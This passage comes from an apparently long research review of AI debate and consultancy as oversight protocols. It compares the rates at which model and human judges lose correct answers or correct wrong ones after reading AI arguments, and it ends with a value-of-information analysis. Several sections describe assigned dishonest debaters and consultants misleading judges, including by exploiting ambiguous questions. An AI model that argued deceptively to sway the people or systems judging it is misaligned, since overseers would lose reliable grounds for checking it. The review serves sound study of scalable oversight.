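Values of *l* and *g* measured on one set of questions may not predict how help will affect accuracy on a harder set. Based on Claude's rates without assigned beliefs, a judge who starts at 51.5% should gain about 4 points from consultancy, and one who starts at 52.3% should gain about 3 points from debate. With assigned background beliefs, Claude started at these accuracies but lost 3.5 points with consultancy and 1.5 with debate. This is a severe test because the beliefs changed the judge as well as its accuracy, though the model and the statements were the same. A break-even accuracy of 63% therefore does not mean that help will benefit every judge who scores less than 63%.

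One reason is that an accurate judge's errors may be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that was 94% accurate corrected 16.7% of its errors on review, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. An operator who switches to a more accurate judge but keeps using the previous judge's gain rate may overestimate how many errors will be corrected.

The mix of questions also affects how well the rates predict accuracy. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. When the mix of levels stayed the same, rates calculated from all levels together predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points. When all the problems came from a single level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8 points.

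Separate rates are useful only when the groups of questions differ, and such groups can be hard to find. Reitich tried six simple features for grouping ordinary school mathematics problems, including question length. Only the number of sentences showed much promise, and because he chose it after seeing the results, it needs testing on new problems. Smaller groups also contain fewer wrong answers, which makes each gain rate less certain.

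Accuracy can change by different amounts on easy and hard questions even if the rates of spoiling right answers and fixing wrong ones are the same for both. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed their own answers to materials science questions, making 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The same two rates at every level could produce this pattern, because the models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions.

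The rates also change with what the judge reads. When Reitich asked a model to revise 357 of its own working programs, it broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received material written by another model. The wording of the request can matter as much. In one test by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Llama3-8B's average loss rate rose from about 9% to 32%, and its average gain rate from 29% to 49%, when the prompt told it to look for errors instead of just repeating the question.

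Which protocol is safer can depend on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the results for people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 imply a loss rate of about 13% in debate and 36% in consultancy, a much wider gap than Claude's 10.5% and 13.6%. An operator should therefore measure the rates with the intended judge on a sample of the intended questions, and again after any change to the judge, the prompt or the mix of questions.

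## Tasks on which model judges did worse with help

Loss and gain rates on one task don't predict those on another well, so it matters which tasks researchers have tested. In the experiments so far, debate usually helped model judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When everyone saw the same material, debate sometimes helped and often changed little, but in several cases it made the judge less accurate than answering alone.

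In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the broadest early comparison. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four models are now old, but the study remains useful because it tested the same judges on several kinds of task and always compared the results with the judges' own direct answers. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article about the question. In five "closed" tasks, everyone saw only the question and two answers. The last task added images, which everyone could see.

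### Questions about a hidden text

When the article was hidden, three of the four judges were more accurate after debate than alone, but Gemma 7B was more accurate alone. The questions came from the QuALITY stories, from a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions for which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer.

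Most of the 28-point gain that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY seems to have come from the quoted text rather than the arguments. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when it read only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. It was least accurate when it read arguments without quotations, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. A closed task has no hidden text to quote, so the judge gets only the arguments.

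### Knowledge, logic and images

Kenton and colleagues took their closed questions from five datasets. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. PrOntoQA has artificial logic puzzles, such as working out from a list of rules whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA without the expert explanations.

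Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, the weakest and strongest judges, were less accurate after debate than when answering directly. GPT-3.5 was more accurate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). The evidence that debate helped GPT-3.5 is weak, because Kenton and colleagues applied a 5% threshold to each comparison separately. Correcting for just the four judges on closed questions would raise the p-value from 0.037 to about 0.15. The tests also pool all five datasets, so they can't show which kind of question caused the losses.

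Kenton and colleagues give little weight to either loss. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 judging copies of itself is weak evidence about oversight, because the judge was no weaker than the debaters. Both points are fair if the question is whether debate will let people supervise much smarter systems. But the two results are still warnings for operators, who may well use one model in every role, perhaps because it is the best available, or use a small judge to save money.

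Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks, so these two judges, which did worse with debate than alone, must have done even worse with a consultant that was wrong half the time. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, consultancy was significantly worse than direct answering, but debate did not differ significantly from direct answering (p = 0.11). That comparison used 128 questions, compared with 640 for the closed tasks, so it could easily have missed a small loss from debate.

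Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The 12 TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that supported its answer. An operator should check for such questions before counting losses, because a judge that switches its answer to an ambiguous question may have been persuaded by a reasonable point. The sample includes every kind of error after debate, though, so the judge may have been wrong on some of these questions before reading the debate.

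Khan and colleagues also ran a few debates on datasets with no hidden text. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate there did no better than direct answering and sometimes did worse, as it did with Gemini Pro 1.5. The judge in all of these tests was the same model as the debaters, so the tests repeat the result for equally capable judges but don't show how debate affects weaker ones.

### School mathematics

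In 2024, researchers repeated the comparison on 100 GSM8K mathematics problems, generating a wrong answer with a worked justification for each. Seven models of varying strength debated in a single round, and four models judged (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). Judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering directly, and debate was only slightly better than consultancy, even though mathematics should suit debate because a judge can check each step of a solution. This agrees with the pooled result of Kenton and colleagues, but 100 problems are too few to rule out modest gains or losses for any one judge.

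Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger fall in a more recent test, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, which paired two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K. With four model calls per problem, competitive debate scored 88.4%, two points below Qwen alone with the same budget. With eight calls, debate fell to 47.4% while Qwen alone scored 91.4%. With 16 calls, debate scored 56.4%. Such an abrupt drop may be due to a fault in the longer debates, such as final answers that the software could not read, rather than bad judging. The four-call result is therefore probably a better measure of how the arguments affected accuracy.

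### Facts about science and technology

The best current evidence on individual judges comes from Carro and colleagues, who published their results in October 2026. A typical pair of statements in their dataset disagrees about whether the supercomputer Frontier was the first public exascale machine or only a petascale one, and the debaters had no source that the judges lacked. Besides Claude Sonnet 4, they tested four other proprietary models as judges, and all four did better than Claude. The table gives results without assigned beliefs, with counts worked back from the published percentages:

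| Judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 | 63% |

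Only GPT-5.2's change is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044). Gemini 3 Flash may have benefited too. All six of its changes were for the better, but the p-value rises from about 0.03 to 0.16 after correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each lost 11 right answers but corrected nearly as many wrong ones, so the losses barely show in their accuracy figures.

The break-even figures are rough because they depend on 14 to 30 wrong answers per judge. No domain expert checked the statements. If a few of the answers marked as correct are wrong, they could account for much of Gemini 3 Flash's 14 errors, and a debate that "corrected" those errors would have led the judge into a mistake.

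Three small open models were less accurate with help. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a statistically significant drop. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but neither drop was significant once Carro and colleagues allowed for repeated judgments on the same statements. Gemma must have changed at least a third of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers.

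Most of Gemma's trouble came from the order of the arguments. Its accuracy was 67.7% when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, which means it picked the first argument 68% of the time when that argument was right and 73% when it was wrong. After the debate, its verdict depended on position and hardly at all on which statement was true. Llama also favoured the first argument, but it picked that argument 83% of the time when it was right and 58% when it was wrong, so its verdict still depended partly on the truth. Averaging over both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, gives a fair estimate of the harm when the order is random. A fixed order would not necessarily have protected Gemma, because it did worse than alone even when the true argument came first.

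Debate could also hurt judges that started with low accuracy. When Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a false background belief about the topic, it got only 33 of 198 judgments right alone. After debate, it got 28 of those wrong and corrected only six of its errors. With a true belief, it corrected 26 of its 27 errors and made no new ones. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all seven of its right answers wrong after debate but corrected 40 of its 191 errors, so its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. On average across true and false beliefs, debate significantly raised accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did not significantly change it for GPT-5.2, and lowered it from 63.1% to 43.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

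### Finding mistakes in another model's work

Debate also made judges less accurate at error detection, where the judge decides whether another model's response contains a mistake. Chen and colleagues used ReaLMistake, a benchmark of responses that people had already checked for errors. It includes 140 GPT-4 responses for each of three tasks: writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. About 62% of the responses contain a mistake. In competitive debate, one model argued that the response contained a mistake and another argued that it didn't. The judge was the same model as the first debater and had the same information as the debaters.

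Chen and colleagues compare the debate with the stronger of the two debating models working alone. This baseline is sensible for choosing between a debate and a single model, but it measures harm to the judge only when the judge is the stronger model, as it was in five of their six pairs. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-70B judged a debate between itself and GPT-4o-mini. Over ten runs, Llama averaged 77.3 out of 100 alone and 71.0 after debate, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.0 alone. Debate therefore lowered Llama's score by about six points, not the ten points that separate its score after debate from GPT-4o-mini's.

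Another test can't show whether debate made the judge less accurate, because Chen and colleagues give no score for that judge alone on the same responses. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated in front of Mistral-7B, a much weaker judge, which scored 53.2. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, but the 29-point gap may reflect a weak judge rather than a harmful debate, since Mistral-7B scored only 53.8 without help on an easier set of responses, from Llama 2. GPT-4o-mini's own score did fall with debate, from 82.2 alone to 61.2 when it judged two copies of itself.

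These scores are not accuracies. They are F2 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged responses that are really faulty) and recall (the share of faulty responses that the judge flags):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The formula gives recall more weight, because a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. But since most responses here are faulty, a judge that flagged every one would have a precision of about 0.62 and a recall of 1, for an F2 score of about 89, higher than any of the models scored alone. A fall in F2 could therefore mean that the debate made the judge flag errors less often, without making it much less accurate.

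Chen and colleagues also published F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally. From the two scores together, one can work out how many of the roughly 420 verdicts were wrong:

| Judge and first debater | Second debater | F2 alone | F2 after debate | Wrong verdicts alone | Wrong verdicts after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 152 | 181 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 152 | 214 |
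| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 152 | 228 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.7 | 80.2 | 150 | 158 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 150 | 178 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 150 | 188 |

Accuracy fell in all six cases, but by much less than F2 in five of them. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell 18 points, from about 64% to about 46%, while its F2 score fell 57 points. Alone, it caught 228 of 259 faulty responses and raised 121 false alarms. After debating DeepSeek-R1, it caught 56 and raised 25 false alarms. The debates led it to accept most of the faulty responses. This is about as bad as the F2 score suggests for an operator who wants to catch errors, but the loss is smaller, though still serious, for one who cares equally about missed errors and false alarms.

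The table comes from single runs at temperature 0. In ten runs at a higher temperature, the four pairs without DeepSeek-R1 also did worse than the judge alone, with average losses of 6 to 38 F2 points. The four pairs that judged the easier Llama 2 responses did worse after debate too. Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival, cooperative format, so they had less reason to tune competitive debate, but losses this consistent are hard to explain by poor tuning alone.

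### What the losing cases have in common

Nearly all the losses came on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The exception is Gemma 7B, which also did worse with debate when the article was hidden from it. Losses are rarer with a hidden text partly because the accuracy of a judge that starts out guessing can't fall much. But seeing everything does not by itself make a judge do worse with help, as GPT-5.2 shows.

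High unassisted accuracy does not reliably predict that a judge will do worse with help. A more accurate judge has more right answers to lose, and Claude Sonnet 4 fits that pattern, but accuracy alone does not show how likely a judge is to abandon those answers. Gemini 3 Flash started at 93% and lost none of its right answers. GPT-4o-mini lost up to 18 points on error detection, even though it started at about 64%, barely better than flagging every response.

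Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, since a very weak judge cannot assess the arguments and an equal one learns little from them. The losses of Gemma 7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini Pro 1.5 fit this idea, as does Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate brought no gain on code and logic tasks when the critic was no better at them than the judge. But GPT-5.2 should then have done worse than Claude Sonnet 4, since it is newer and probably closer in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap on its own.

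Judges may also do worse with debaters from their own model family, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with itself. But Gemini Pro 1.0 judged Gemini Pro 1.5 without a significant loss of accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B did badly with debaters from another developer.

None of these features explains the two most informative comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were both about 85% accurate alone on the same statements, and the same model argued both sides for each judge. After the arguments, Claude changed 10.5% of its right answers and GPT-5.2 changed 1.2%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On error detection, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same scores alone, and they debated each other about the same responses. The debate added 29 wrong verdicts when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but only eight when Llama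 was. An operator who tested only one judge from either pair would have badly misjudged how debate affected the other.

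## When human judges did worse with help

People also give up right answers after AI help, but debate has worked better with human judges than with model judges. In the main experiments with people, debate either raised accuracy or made no significant difference. The clearest drops in accuracy came when people worked with a single AI that was sometimes wrong.

### Early debates about short stories

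The earliest tests used paid human writers in place of AI systems. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Opposing writers worked independently, so neither argument responded to the other.

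The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They could always open the story, but it was about 5,000 words long, too long to read in that time. Judges rotated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with the quotations and arguments. Nobody judged the same question twice.

For each question, the researchers had chosen a wrong answer that had tempted earlier readers. Some of these answers had fooled people in a hurry, some had seemed the most plausible wrong choice to people who had read the whole story, and about half had done both. The table gives the judges' accuracy for each kind:

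| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story alone | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Judges were always most accurate with the quotations and no arguments. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points, but judges still did better than with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect, but the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern. An operator whose debaters quote from a source should therefore also test the quotations by themselves.

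In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the arguments failed because they never answered each other. They paid writers to rebut the existing arguments, chose better judges by keeping the top 16 of 32 people from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, which paid off only if they were less than 60% sure under one payment scheme, or less than 75% sure under the other.

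Judges gave the most right answers, 74.8%, when they saw no arguments and had little incentive to abstain. With the same incentive, they got 72.8% right when they saw arguments and 72.2% when they also saw counter-arguments, while wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 21%. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain, about 82 to 83% of the answers they gave were right, with or without arguments.

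None of the arguments' effects was significant, and with only 16 judges, a fall of two or three points could easily be chance. But these judges were also more accurate without help than those in later debate experiments, so their accuracy had more room to fall. About 81% of the answers they gave were right when they saw no arguments and had little incentive to abstain.

### Hiding the story from the judge

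Michael and colleagues obtained a much better result for debate after changing several things at once. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters could respond to each other, and the judge could question them and choose when to stop. Most of the people who argued came from New York University's debate team. Judges were 84% accurate after debate and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

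The study has no condition in which judges answered without help, but judges nearly always began close to 50%. Compared with that starting point, consultancy helped a great deal, and debate helped more.

The judges were also unusually well prepared. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, most had experience of competitive debate, and they learned the right answer after every session. Even so, in a third of their mistakes after debate, they had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their preferred answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving to produce one.

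### Claims about COVID-19

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* started with more knowledge, so help had more room to make them less accurate. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. GPT-4o had access to reference sources when it argued, and the judges could ask it questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

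Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where overall accuracy hardly changed, the two groups moved in opposite directions. People with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Judges' beliefs | Protocol | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
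| Mainstream | Debate | 20 of 149 | 36 of 83 | 76% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 52 of 144 | 35 of 83 | 54% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 23 of 134 | 38 of 82 | 73% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 33 of 131 | 44 of 90 | 66% |

People with mainstream beliefs corrected almost exactly as many wrong answers in consultancy as in debate. The whole difference in accuracy came from switching from right answers to wrong ones, which they did in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of all debate sessions (p < 0.01).

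The fall from 63.4% to 55.9% is less certain. An exact McNemar's test on 52 losses and 35 gains gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the test treats the sessions as independent even though each person judged several claims. The evidence that these judges lost more right answers with consultancy than with debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that consultancy made them less accurate than they were with no help.

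Much of the harm came from consultants who argued against a right answer. When they did, people whose general beliefs matched the scientific consensus gave up 46 of 76 right answers, compared with 25 of 64 for sceptics. This is a warning for anyone who wants to use consultancy with well-informed people.

Lucky guesses do not seem to account for all the losses. Judges who rated their initial confidence at 70 or more still lost 26.7% of their right answers in consultancy and 13.1% in debate. Those with confidence below 40 lost 40.7% in consultancy but only 11.8% in debate. High confidence does not prove that a judge knew the answer, but consultancy needs a strong justification if it reverses about a quarter of confident right answers.

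### Facts about science and technology

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 92 people read a debate by themselves, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). They changed 4 of their 38 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers. The 80 people who questioned a consultant showed no significant change in accuracy (51.25% to 48.75%). They changed 18 of their 41 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16 of their 39 wrong answers.

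The consultancy group's average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. An operator who asked the consultancy group whether the consultant had helped would probably have got a misleading answer.

The debate group began below chance because about half its members held a false general belief about their topic. Those 45 people started at 20% accuracy. A group that starts this low has few right answers to lose, and even guessing again would raise its accuracy towards 50%. Guessing does not explain the result, though, because the group lost only four of its 38 right answers. If all 92 people had guessed again, they would have lost about 19.

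Four losses are too few to estimate the loss rate precisely, but another 232 people in the study read debates and answered again before joining a group discussion. One group of 127 lost 7 of 66 right answers, and the other group of 105 lost 14 of 53. Across all three groups, people lost 25 of 157 right answers (16%) and corrected 58 of 167 wrong ones (35%), and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

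These combined rates give a break-even accuracy of about 69%, fairly close to the 73% and 76% for debates about COVID-19. In both studies people started well below that level, so the formula predicts a gain. Neither study shows that debate would help people who already get 85% of such questions right.

### Advice from a single AI

Most people who use AI to check an answer ask one system rather than hold a debate. The system usually gives its best estimate of the truth, and they decide whether to believe it. This resembles open consultancy, and two biases can lead people to misjudge the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against its answer. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

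In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of every four.

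Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answers. When the direct answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right one in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference was not significant. They did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong. This exploratory analysis gives some evidence that reading arguments for both answers protects people from a mistaken adviser.

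A second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Participants were 74% accurate without the suggestions and 73% accurate with them. The model's answers were again 75% accurate.

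On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after searching the web, which should have exposed some of the mistakes. This happened even in the part of the experiment that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, since a person who finds support for one claim in an explanation may come to trust the whole explanation. Alternatively, the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones on which web searches tend to mislead non-experts.

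Ten more people did the same research without any AI and scored 73% on average. The group was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from seeing the model's answers. But their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had help. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had help, while two others got only 50% and 58%. If that difference is real, AI advice may pull everyone's accuracy towards the AI's own, which helps weak judges and holds back strong ones.

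Researchers who study clinical decision support (software that advises doctors on diagnoses and prescriptions) have long counted the cases in which bad advice reverses a correct decision, as a loss rate does. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that automation bias gets worse under mental load but also occurs when people have only one task. Having only to judge therefore does not by itself protect a debate judge from automation bias.

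### Which parts of the advice do harm

An AI adviser can provide evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence rating, which can have different effects. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated them in an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters checked whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, with help from an AI that searched the web. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assisting AI had low confidence, the ones the researchers wanted to leave to people. The assisting AI was right on 60.5% of them, and raters without its help were right on 69.3%.

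Nine other groups, each with about 70 people, saw different parts of the AI's output. Only one format raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters did better than unassisted raters when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts increased both the benefit and the harm. Raters then got 86% right where the AI was right, compared with 71% without help, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out, so average accuracy barely reflected the harm.

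Jain and colleagues also tried a debate format, which showed two complete AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. It didn't significantly help raters where the AI was right, and it didn't hurt them where the AI was wrong. Raters may have skipped the debate because it was twice as long as any other format. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

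As the raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence ratings now made raters less accurate than they were alone (p = 0.004). It lowered the odds of a right answer by about 27%, which would lower a rater's accuracy from 75% to about 69%.

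One would expect this if the gain and loss rates stayed the same while unassisted accuracy rose past the break-even point. The experiment can't confirm that explanation because different people rated with and without help, so no rater's answers before and after help can be paired. Either way, an operator who measures the effect of help on new raters needs to measure it again once those raters have experience.

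Wrong advice does not always lower accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's top answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant.

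Xu and colleagues describe the uneven gains as overreliance. Their reading of individual responses supports this, since some people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut and others fixed on the first suggestion when the second was right. But the averages show a lack of improvement, not a drop in accuracy. People who start at 28% accuracy have few right answers to give up, and a second suggestion can correct them when the first is wrong.

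The same study tested another kind of help, in which the model split each question into smaller ones, people answered the ones where the model's confidence was low, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose on several tasks but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA's science questions. The size of that fall is very uncertain because the low-confidence set included at most about 15 GPQA questions. The model also produced the final answer, so the result may have been wrong even when people answered their parts correctly.

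### How far people and models differ

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper contrasts humans, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. Much of that contrast comes from how accurate the judges were before debate. People lost 16% of their right answers in debate and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 10.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people were right only about half the time beforehand, while Claude was right 85% of the time. If people had started at 85% and still lost right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen by about eight percentage points, slightly more than Claude's six.

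That calculation is probably too pessimistic about people. Many of their right answers must have been guesses, and someone who knows 85% of the answers should be harder to talk out of them. The calculation still shows that the human gains are weak evidence that people resist bad arguments better than models do.

The difference between people and Claude is clearer among judges who started with a false belief. Across the three groups that read debates, people with a false general belief corrected 34 of 103 wrong answers. Claude, with a false belief in its system prompt, corrected 13 of 172. People may be more willing to revise such beliefs. But the people held their own beliefs, while Claude was instructed to adopt one and may have kept it because it was following those instructions.

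In consultancy, people looked more vulnerable than Claude, abandoning 44% of their right answers while Claude abandoned 14%. People who started at 51% accuracy could abandon about that many just by guessing again. But in the COVID-19 sessions, judges abandoned far more right answers when the consultant argued against them than when it agreed, so consultants do seem to change minds.

Models also differ from each other at least as much as Claude differs from people, so a trial with one model is weak evidence of how people will respond, even if the final scores match. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were 70.1% accurate after debate and the standard model judge was 69.8% accurate, but those figures do not show whether people and the model kept correct answers, lost them or corrected wrong ones on the same questions.

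## Why a judge gives up a correct answer

Any judge could ignore the arguments and answer alone, so a judge who becomes less accurate after reading them must have used them badly. Probability theory gives a standard for how much weight the arguments deserved.

### Free information should not hurt

In 1967 the statistician I.J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

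The proof is short. Suppose a judge must pick A or B and scores one point for the right answer. Without a transcript, the judge makes one choice and picks whichever answer is likelier overall. With a transcript, the judge can pick the likelier answer separately for each transcript *t* that might turn up:

Σ max[P(A and *t*), P(B and *t*)] ≥ max[P(A), P(B)]

The left-hand side is the judge's expected accuracy with the transcript, and the right-hand side is the judge's expected accuracy alone. The left can't be smaller, because the judge can always ignore the transcript and give the answer they would have given alone.

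The result depends on the judge being able to do that. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can harm a cautious agent without exact probabilities if the agent has to act on it. Carro and colleagues came close to requiring this when they forbade their model judges, in the debate prompt, to rely on general knowledge. Good's proof also assumes that taking in the information has no drawbacks of its own, so it does not cover a transcript so long that the judge forgets the question.

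Good's result also concerns what the judge expects, which may differ from what happens. Hosiasson showed that more evidence raises the gains a person expects and, separately, that it raises actual gains if the person's probabilities match real frequencies. So when a judge loses more accuracy than chance can explain, some of its probabilities are wrong. It may give the arguments too much weight compared with what it already knew, either because it overestimates their strength or because it is less sure of its first answer than its record justifies.

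### Weighing a transcript in odds

A judge who is 90% sure of A gives it odds of 9 to 1. The judge should weigh a transcript by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a transcript appears when B is right than when A is right. If the transcript favours B by 2 to 1, the odds for A fall to 9 to 2, or about 82%, and the judge should keep A. But if the judge treats the same transcript as favouring B by 20 to 1, the odds for A fall to 9 to 20, or about 31%, and the judge switches to B.

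Suppose a judge is 90% sure of A on each of 100 questions, and A is right on 90 of them. The debater for B makes a convincing case on 8 of the 10 questions where B is right (80%) and on 36 of the 90 where A is right (40%), a ratio of 2 to 1. A judge who always keeps A scores 90. A judge who switches whenever the case for B is convincing corrects 8 answers but gets 36 wrong that were right, and scores 62. The convincing cases were real evidence for B, so this judge was right to become less sure of A but wrong to switch.

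*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information as the amount it raises an ideal agent's expected score. In this example the value is zero, because no transcript is strong enough to change an ideal judge's verdict. Debates can therefore be informative but useless to an accurate judge, who can only lower their expected score by changing a verdict in response.

The same method shows whether a real judge should trust its changes of mind. A change of mind is evidence about whether the first answer was correct, and its likelihood ratio is the gain rate divided by the loss rate. For Claude Sonnet 4 in consultancy, this ratio was about 1.7 to 1, while the odds that its first answer was correct were 5.4 to 1. Claude would therefore have scored higher if it had always kept its first answer.

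When people read debates in the same study, their changes of mind were evidence of about 2.2 to 1 in favor of the new answer, only slightly stronger than Claude's, but their first answers had roughly even odds of being correct.

### A case exists for either answer

In a debate with assigned sides, a debater argues for B whether or not B is right, so the existence of a case for B has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and should not change how likely the judge thinks B is. Fluency, detail and confidence should not change it either, if the debater would have shown as much of them when defending a false answer. The judge has to estimate how strong the case for B is relative to the opposing case, and how much weaker it would be by that measure if B were false.

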